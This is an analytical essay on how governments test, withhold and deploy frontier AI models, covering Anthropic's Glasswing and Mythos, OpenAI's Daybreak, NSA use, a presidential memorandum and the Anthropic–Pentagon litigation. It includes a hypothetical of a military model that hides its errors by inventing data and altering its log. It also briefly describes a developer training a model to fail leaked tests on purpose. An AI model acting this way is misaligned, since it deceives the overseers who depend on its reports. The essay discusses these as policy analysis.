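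Even the company may not know the result. Its promise applies if testing "finds" a dangerous capability, but the wording does not specify who must find it. If NSA evaluators discover that the model can take down a power grid and decide that it is not "appropriate" to share the assessment, the company can honestly say that it knows of no such finding. It can then release the model without breaking the literal terms of its promise, although the promise was meant to cover such models.

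An agency that found a model could break into a foreign power grid would usually have good reason to warn the company, since American grids are at risk too. But the capability that makes the model dangerous in criminals' hands would also be useful to an intelligence service. Officials who wanted to keep it for themselves might ask the company to withhold the model without explaining why, or let a filtered version go on sale and keep the unfiltered one. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done either, but the public record could look the same if it had.

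Finally, outsiders don't know what officials did with the model after the test. They might have deleted it, used it to repair government networks, or passed it to an offensive unit. The third possibility matters most to a foreign government deciding whether to believe in the developer's restraint, because a model that an American company withholds from the public but an American intelligence agency uses may be more threatening to that government than one everybody has.

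Each thing the public might see in June fits several quite different histories:

| What the public sees | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| The company releases the model on schedule | The test found nothing; or it found the danger and the company added filters; or it found the danger and nobody told the company; or the company never submitted the model |
| The company releases the model three months late | The company was fixing a danger that officials had found; or an agency wanted the model to itself for longer; or the company had an ordinary engineering problem |
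| The company never releases the model | The company kept its promise; or it dropped the model for commercial reasons. In either case an agency may still be using it |

The company's announcement gives an outsider little evidence about whether the model is dangerous. It is evidence only to the extent that a company with a dangerous model would have been less likely to make it. Suppose an outsider initially puts the chance that the model is dangerous at one in five. If the company would make the same announcement either way, the estimate should stay at one in five. A reputation for honesty makes the announcement stronger evidence, but even an honest company cannot report a result it never received.

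The public would still have some information, such as the transparency report that California's SB 53 requires, and independent researchers can test a model once it is on sale. These sources provide much less information about withheld models and versions without filters than about the public versions of released models. Withheld models and unfiltered versions are also the ones to which a security agency is most likely to have exclusive access.

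A developer could avoid part of the problem by tying its promise to its own tests and publishing the results. The promise would then be easier to check but weaker, because the company would not have to act on dangers that only a government laboratory can detect.

### The case for secrecy, and the replies

The government has good reasons to classify tests of hacking ability. Campus Technology points out that detailed offensive benchmarks could help attackers evaluate or improve their own systems. Publishing a benchmark built on real weaknesses in military or industrial software would be even worse, because it would reveal those weaknesses.

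Keeping tests secret also protects their accuracy. If the questions and answers leak onto the internet, they may end up in the next model's training data. That model could then score well by recalling the answers, and evaluators would overestimate its ability. A developer that wanted to avoid the "covered" label could also train its model to fail the leaked questions while remaining just as capable at everything else.

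Results can be sensitive too. From a report that a particular model is good at breaking into a particular kind of equipment, criminals would learn which model to steal or trick and which equipment to attack. A foreign intelligence service might also use the report to infer what American agencies can do. Companies also have an interest in secrecy, because a review can expose information about a model's design that competitors want.

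These arguments justify hiding technical findings much better than they justify hiding basic facts about a review. Knowing that the government reviewed a certain model for 24 days would do little to help someone attack a power grid. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release and that some technical detail should be secret. But she argues that secrecy should cover only particular technical findings, and that the public should know that a review took place, how long it lasted and how it ended.

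De Mooy's main precedent is export control. For decades the US government has published the thresholds, such as encryption key length, at which its rules apply to encryption and computer hardware, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations without seeing those methods.

The comparison is imperfect because a company can read the length of a key off its own design, whereas a threshold of hacking ability is hard to state without describing the test that measures it. De Mooy suggests publishing categories of capability, or using a measure such as computing power as an initial screen. She concedes that computing power is a poor definition of danger, because later training can change what a model can do without much more computation. A published category such as "can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help" would be vaguer than a key length,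 but it would still give developers and the public a rough idea of what the government was looking for.

Officials have a better argument for hiding outcomes than De Mooy allows. If the government announced that an unreleased model was exceptionally dangerous, thieves would know which company's computers to break into. Yet developers sometimes make such announcements themselves. Anthropic publicized Mythos's hacking ability while still restricting access to the model, which suggests that a company with adequate security can tolerate the attention. The government could also wait until a model was on general release before disclosing that it had been covered. By then, people would already know the model existed, and anyone could test its general abilities.

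The technical arguments don't explain why the August framework is secret. It reportedly contains definitions, confidentiality rules and conditions of access, and the official who defended withholding it did not say that publication would help attackers. The government may have other reasons, such as protecting negotiations with companies or keeping its freedom to change the terms. Those are ordinary reasons for discretion, and weaker ones than the danger of publishing a working attack.

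Secret testing also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and information about cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target. Outsiders cannot judge whether the precautions are good enough, though they would struggle to judge any intelligence agency's precautions.

### Can embedded evaluators see classified work?

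An outsider who can read secret material might vouch for it without publishing it. Developers have begun to give outside assessors this role for their own commercial secrets. Amodei, quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), says an embedded evaluator's job is to verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents and help assess alignment. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, evaluators study the evidence and share their conclusions.

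Under US rules, a person normally needs both a security clearance and an official need to know to see classified information. The government decides on both, so a developer cannot grant either by contract. "Employee-like access" therefore does not by itself let an evaluator see classified work, just as a job at the company does not let an engineer without a clearance see it.

Two of OpenAI's assessors have published the scopes of their projects, and both cover the company's own work rather than government testing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert control over themselves or their successors. The team will look at training, evaluations, internal deployment and how detectable a model's reasoning is. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*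 describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations.

Even for unclassified work, OpenAI gives assessors less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. He pledged "employee level" access in September, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but also concludes that the pilot falls short of the pledge.

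Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to what Amodei described. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment, a place to work and access to internal tools. They could notice signs of a government project without seeing any classified document, such as engineers preparing a version of a model with its filters removed, or a large share of the company's computers being used for work that nobody will explain. These signs would not reveal what an agency found in a test, but they could show that an announced pause was incomplete.

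Evaluators may not be able to tell the public what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how such limits work for commercial secrets. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information.

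That right to describe the gaps lets readers of the METR assessment know that they are missing most of the best evidence, so they can discount its conclusions accordingly. Apollo Research negotiated a comparable right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work at OpenAI. But these agreements are with companies and do not bind the government. An agency can classify the fact that it tested a model, and an evaluator who learned of the test under a clearance could then be unable to disclose even that something was missing from the report.

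An evaluator without a clearance may not know that a classified project exists. METR can describe the redactions in its own report because it knows what Anthropic removed, but it cannot describe a classified project that nobody has told it about. If such an evaluator reports that a company has kept its commitments, that finding can cover only what the evaluator was able to see.

Gyges doubts that METR can check Anthropic even within that part, because some of METR's staff have close social ties to AI companies and Anthropic can revoke its access. Giving METR's staff security clearances would not answer this objection, and it would allow the government to end their access too.

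The executive order leaves room for outside experts by letting officials share assessments with "researchers" as well as developers where they think it appropriate. The senators asked whether independent experts could join the benchmarking. An expert with a security clearance could compare the government's result with what the company did next and say publicly whether the company had acted on it. The agency would have to agree in advance to let the expert publish an unfavourable answer, because the public would learn nothing from an expert who could report only good news.

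## When does use for cyber defence amount to release?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair software before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic had no plans to release the model generally, and rated it above all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the flaws it found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and one in video software, on a line of code that automated tests had reached five million times without catching the problem.

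In June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. If so, withholding Mythos only delayed the wider availability of such models, and the delay did little good unless somebody used it to repair software. It is difficult to limit access to defensive work and to keep the group with access small enough that Anthropic can still claim to be withholding the model.

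### Why the exception is hard to bound

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use." A model that finds a weakness in a bank's software can help either the bank or a thief. Barring the model from exploiting flaws would not solve this, because defenders often need to show that an attacker could use a flaw before they know how urgently to fix it.

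The difference between a security test and an attack is usually the owner's permission. A tester working for a power company and a criminal might ask a model for identical help, and a filter based only on the request cannot distinguish between them. Developers therefore check the customer's identity, employer and stated purpose. These checks should keep out most anonymous criminals, but they are less useful against an approved customer who later changes purpose. An intelligence service may also have lawful reasons both to test systems and to attack them.

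Repairs also lag behind discoveries. Researchers conventionally publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update. Until users update, a list of flaws is itself dangerous, and a larger defensive programme produces more of these lists.

### The programmes of 2026

Glasswing started with 11 named organisations besides Anthropic (including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase) and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to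 150 more organizations* (2026).

Later that month Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It offered a small group of defenders Claude Mythos 5, which it described as the same model with some safeguards lifted. Both soon went offline because of a US export directive, and Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations with the government's approval.

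OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. In May it gave selected defenders a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, and in June it launched the full version for them. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, against 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. The small gap suggests that defenders gained more from the model refusing fewer of their requests than from its extra skill.

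The government was more directly involved in OpenAI's next launch. In June the White House asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved users, Semafor reported, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model". Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks publicly warned that restricting access to the best American models could undercut Trump's strategy for winning the AI race.

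On 10 August OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses less than the standard GPT-5.6 Sol. Days earlier it had delayed a stronger model, Astra, over its hacking ability, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes. The two decisions are consistent under OpenAI's safety framework, because the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level but rated GPT-5.6-Cyber "High", one level down. The framework rates what a model can do and, as The Next Web points out, does not govern who receives it. Daybreak deals with that separately, through identity checks, monitoring, limits on use and legal attestations.

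Anthropic's current models show that a single model can be both released and withheld. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November at the same price and share an underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A promise not to release "the model" would make little sense here, because Anthropic has released it with one set of filters and restricts access to it without them.

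Where that line falls depends on how the filters work, and the company can move it without training anything new. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, though Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the filters make fewer mistakes or let more dangerous work through.

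### The clearinghouse and the choice of recipients

In July the administration opened a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, where companies, infrastructure operators and government bodies can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It is part of the Treasury and has support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the cybersecurity agency CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. One aim is to stop several organisations from scanning the same code.

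Nobody has to take part or report a flaw. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned at the time that Congress had authorised the main legal protections for sharing such information only until 30 September. Without that protection, a company might hesitate to tell the government about flaws in its own products. It might also worry about who else would see the reports. Inside Privacy explains that the NSA's director had a consulting role in setting up the clearinghouse, but this does not show that the agency can use reported flaws for espionage.

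Until then, OpenAI and Anthropic had mostly chosen for themselves which defenders got access. That month CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the companies' lists of partners would now need explicit government approval. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays that report and a White House official's denial, which said that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The official added that the companies alone decide the "timing and scope of releases", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*.

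CNBC's sources described lists of early partners, while the official's denial was about releases, so both accounts could be accurate. Two documents provide firmer evidence that the government has some part in choosing who gets access. Executive Order 14409 provides for developers and officials to select trusted partners together, and Anthropic's customer guide, *Cyber Verification Program*, states that the company reviews every application for its highest level of cyber access "in collaboration with the US government". Neither document establishes a veto, but the GPT-5.6 launch shows that a request can be enough to change who gets a model.

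K&L Gates describes the Gold Eagle clearinghouse as separate from the order's process for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access. The Next Web's claim that the new approvals are linked to Gold Eagle is therefore doubtful.

### The NSA and offensive use

On 19 April Axios reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, even though the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It was unclear what the NSA was using the model for, but it may have been ordinary defence. CPO Magazine wrote that the agency was believed to have scanned its own systems for weaknesses. Two days later Axios reported, again from unnamed sources, that CISA, the main civilian agency for cyber defence, did not have access. If both reports were right, an intelligence agency had gained access before CISA under an exception that Anthropic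 justified by defence.

The Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the model could be used against networks in China or Iran, but it is unclear whether the engineers take part in live operations. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* attributes the account to unnamed "people familiar with the arrangement".

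When Glasswing launched, Anthropic said publicly that it was discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials. This shows that both sides had considered offence, but not that an operation took place. The report of offensive use is therefore serious but unconfirmed.

If the report is accurate, the argument for giving defenders a head start does not cover this use. Defenders benefit when everyone repairs a flaw quickly, but the agency would have a reason to delay repairs to flaws its offensive unit plans to exploit, even though such repairs were the justification for restricting the model.

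### Repairs and leaks

Glasswing's results are easiest to see in open-source software, which anyone can inspect. In a progress report of 22 May, Anthropic said it had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos rated serious. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws and confirmed 62.4% as serious. Anthropic had told maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after the code, about an estimated 530 serious flaws. The maintainers had patched 75 of these, and some had asked the company to slow down.

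The backlog then grew. The security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public figures by November, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. VulnCheck also found 1,654 duplicates and noted that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

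These figures probably make the programme look worse than it is. Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public, and the 217 fixes are about 3% of those, compared with 0.6% of all findings. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the count also leaves out repairs that members such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly in their own products. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October. Microsoft patched a record 1,413 flaws that month, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*, but the total does not show how many of them Mythos had found.

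When Anthropic (2026) announced further help for infrastructure operators and open-source projects in October, it conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The case for early access is strongest for organisations that own the code and have staff to repair it, and weaker for people who can only report flaws for volunteers to fix. Some repair work does not need a withheld model. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning product for businesses, customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

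There is little public evidence of leakage. The June export directive followed suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026). These suspicions do not prove that the group had access, and the article does not establish how it might have got in. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, but the attackers may have found those flaws without Mythos or learned of them after they became public.

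### Five tests, applied to Glasswing

Five features of an access programme help to show whether a company is still withholding a model.

The number of users matters most for leakage. Suppose each organisation has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance per year of leaking its access. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 5%. With 200 it is 18%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. The real rate is unknown, but anyone running a programme for thousands of organisations should expect leaks. Anthropic wrote in June that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

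Defenders have a head start if their exclusive access lasts only until the public gets the model or until they finish an agreed round of repairs. If that access has no end point, outsiders have little reason to regard the arrangement as temporary rather than as a permanent product.

Permitted purposes should be defined by whose systems a customer may test and with whose permission, since "defence" is too broad. Only the safeguards that obstruct that work should be removed. Logs that the developer can read let it notice misuse and cut off the customer.

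In October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing into its expanded Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels. Defense Access covers work such as responding to attacks and confirming flaws. Red Team Access also allows customers to simulate attacks and develop exploits. Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access, which is for authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids.

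| Test | Glasswing, April to June | Verification programme, from October |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | No default limit for Defense Access; up to 75 users per organisation for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access |
| Length of access | No fixed end | No fixed end; includes future models |
| Permitted purposes | Finding and fixing flaws in members' own and open-source software, including by simulated attack | Authorised work on the customer's own systems by default; separate approval for work on clients' systems |
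| Safeguards removed | From Mythos 5 onwards, some of those on Fable 5 | Some cyber safeguards, depending on the level; biology safeguards remain |
| Logging | No rule in the launch announcement | Compulsory data retention, with exemptions for some organisations |

In its first months, Glasswing gave restricted access to Mythos and did not amount to a release. It had few members, and most could repair important software themselves. They used Mythos through Anthropic's or a cloud provider's service, so Anthropic could cut them off. Outsiders could be less sure who the members were, because Anthropic had publicly named only 12 of the organisations involved. Anthropic also did not explain in its launch announcement how it would monitor them.

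Defense Access comes much closer to release. A freelance researcher can apply with an ordinary Pro subscription, a government photo ID and a description of the work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. These checks are harder for a criminal to get past than an ordinary sign-up page, and the safeguards are stricter than at the higher levels. But almost any security worker may join, and there is no limit on numbers, so the programme is better described as release to verified customers than as an exception for a few defenders.

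The two higher levels are still restricted. Organisations must prove that they do this kind of work, run background checks and secure their devices. If each of roughly 200 Glasswing members has 25 approved users, about 5,000 people have Specialized Access.

Logging is the programme's least reliable protection, because organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can keep it for internal use. A security agency would have good reason to want such an exemption. The published rules would not allow the agency to break into a foreign network, because a government team must confirm that someone with authority over each system has approved the test. But those rules govern a commercial programme, and an agency could negotiate different ones in a separate contract.

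The distinction between access and release also affects the pause on general release that Anthropic announced in November. The verification programme covers "new models moving forward", so the company could give its next frontier model to everyone with Defense Access without breaking the literal terms of the pause. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

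## Can a government overrule a company that holds back or withdraws a model?

Anthropic can cut off a bank that uses Mythos through Anthropic's own service, but since June 2026 it has been US policy that no supplier should be able to cut off the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The policy followed a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for two purposes and the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain. A government can clearly stop buying from a developer that attaches conditions to its models, but it is much less clear that it can force the developer to supply a model without them.

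### Memorandum 11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gives orders to agencies and affects companies through their contracts with those agencies.

Section 2(a) of the memorandum requires agencies to form close partnerships with AI companies so that security staff can widely use the strongest frontier models "without delay", but it does not specify when the delay starts. If it starts at public release, agencies only have to get models as soon as ordinary customers do. Section 4(a) supports this reading because it orders faster procurement to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to security staff. If the delay starts when a developer finishes a model, agencies should also ask for models that the public cannot get. A developer that withholds a model from everyone does not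 violate the memorandum on either reading, but on the second it is refusing something that agencies have orders to seek.

Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on, or to "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Because the rule concerns capability, a supplier's promise never to disable a system would not be enough.

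The wording leaves it unclear whether government approval would make both shutdowns and modifications acceptable, or only modifications. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* applies prior approval to all of these acts. This reading is more sensible because an agency might want the maker's help stopping a system that had gone wrong.

The phrase "prevent use of" could also be read broadly. A model that refuses certain requests prevents some uses even though nobody at the company intervenes, so the clause could cover safeguards trained into a model as well as remote controls. However, the memorandum does not expressly ban usage limits. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, concludes in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, that the clause settles who controls a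 deployed system but not who decides which uses are lawful.

Section 3(b) requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. Agencies can terminate for convenience, which requires no fault by the company, or for default, which alleges a breach and can leave the company paying for a replacement. The rule extends to subcontractors.

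An agency head can waive the penalty for up to a year, for reasons such as operational need or testing, and must report each waiver to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The memorandum does not require a report to Congress or the public, and it does not rule out a new waiver when the old one expires. Breaking Defense reads the waiver as allowing the NSA's use of Mythos during the administration's dispute with the model's maker.

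A classified annex to the memorandum was due within 90 days, by 3 September, so outsiders cannot tell whether the public text is the whole rule. The annex might cover access to unreleased models. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that agencies will turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements, which may be easier to obtain than the annex.

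### A fault in a model the armed forces already use

Suppose an army uses a frontier model to sort reports from drones and draft supply plans. Eight months after delivery, the developer's researchers discover that during very long tasks the model sometimes hides its mistakes by inventing data and altering its log. The developer has publicly promised to withdraw any model with a serious alignment fault, and it takes the public version offline that evening.

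The developer in the example probably cannot do the same to the army's copy and could only ask the army to stop. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the Anthropic dispute, Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon directly or through a contractor, and the delivered copy does not change. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down that copy, or see what users ask it. To correct a fault, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it.

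The memorandum gives the army conflicting duties. The army must adopt the best models quickly and keep suppliers from disabling them, but the paragraph that bars suppliers from disabling a system also requires the army to ensure that its AI is reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A commander who ignored the warning would therefore depart from the policy as much as one who let the developer switch the model off.

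The decision belongs to the army, which can stop using the model, restrict it to short tasks, or keep it until a replacement arrives. A good reason for this is that if soldiers rely on the model during an attack, its sudden loss could be more dangerous than a fault that appears only in long tasks. But the army, which knows the missions, may be unable to reproduce the fault without the developer's methods, and the developer understands the fault but cannot look at the army's prompts to see whether they trigger it.

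| Copy of the model | Can the developer switch it off alone? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Yes | The developer |
| Military service on the developer's own computers | Technically yes, but the memorandum tells agencies to remove that ability | The agency, once the contract contains such a clause |
| Static copy on a classified network | No | The agency |
| Unreleased successor | It can decline to deliver the model | The developer, unless a contract or a compulsory order requires delivery |

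If the army keeps using the model, the developer can refuse to renew the contract. It can also announce that a model it considers unsafe is still in service, unless secrecy rules forbid it. One refusal is hardly a repeated pattern of conduct. A company that asked the army to retire three models in two years would be at greater risk of being found to show such a pattern, because the memorandum has no exception for withdrawals made for safety reasons. The memorandum also creates no right that companies can enforce in court, so the developer would have to rely on its contract, other statutes or the Constitution.

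### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had made large exceptions for the government before their dispute. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, since March 2025. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. A monitoring program scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores.

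Two prohibitions remained, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on lethal autonomous warfare. Both were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. With these terms in place, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables things that existing law "was not written to address". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

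On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

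The formal designation reached Anthropic on 4 March. It relied on a power that Congress created in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems from sabotage by an adversary. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the four-page case for it, argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during operations, and complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On the morning the letter arrived, Michael told Amodei by email that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

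The Pentagon had acted under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and on 27 August ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and had violated the 2010 statute.

By then the government had largely dropped its claim about remote sabotage. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but argued that it could not trust Anthropic, because the company might secretly alter a model before delivery to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". This argument is stronger, since tests before deployment could miss a carefully hidden behaviour. But the same concern applies to any supplier with views about war, and Lin found no evidence in the record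 that Anthropic would do this. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

The other case concerned a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing. Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, records that the appeals court in Washington sided with the government in April, refusing to suspend the exclusion. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial management of military AI "during an active military conflict".

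The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use in its systems presented a risk covered by the law.

Critics object to how broadly the majority read the statute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling although Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. CCIA, an industry association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now know less about what could get them excluded. The ruling also matters for the army example, because a developer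 that presses the armed forces to retire a faulty model risks more than losing one contract if a dispute over terms can help support a finding of supply-chain risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

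The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain for now, but Lin's ruling strikes down the wider bans on federal agencies and on contractors' unrelated business. Government lawyers had already backed away from Hegseth's announcement before that ruling. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an update on the law firm Wiley's site, lists their assurances to the court, including that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

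The government never obtained an order forcing Anthropic to drop its two limits, but it made refusal expensive. Anthropic feared losing "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue if all the measures stood. Yet by April, officials were discussing uses of Mythos with the company. The government evidently wanted Anthropic's strongest model while defending its right to exclude Anthropic as a risk.

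### What other military contracts allow

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Its published terms rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, but OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes and tied its limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. Anthropic had wanted prohibitions on similar uses that would hold even where the law allowed them. OpenAI also relied on practical controls, such as running its models only in the cloud with its own safeguards and having cleared staff involved. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

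OpenAI's practical controls could prevent misuse more effectively than a clause that Anthropic could not enforce. But they are in tension with the memorandum that followed in June. A supplier that runs the model and its safeguards can usually change or stop both, and agencies must now remove that ability or require their approval for its use.

The contracts are only partly public. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. They cover July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". All four provide for the company and the military to exchange information. One document reflects OpenAI's deployment on classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting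 for the other companies' equivalents. Many pages are heavily redacted, which limits how well outsiders can check a company's public summary against what it signed.

Agencies also want models that refuse less. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to enable the work. A disease agency has legitimate questions about dangerous pathogens that a developer would not want a model to answer for everyone. The change still creates a group of users with weaker safeguards, and a company would mislead the public if it made a promise about "our models" without mentioning that group.

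### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them. Section 101 allows the president to make a company accept defence orders and fill them before its other work, if it is capable of doing so. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Another section lets the government demand information, and the Biden administration invoked the Act in 2023 to make developers report on their largest training runs. (The Act's provisions on voluntary agreements are a separate matter.)

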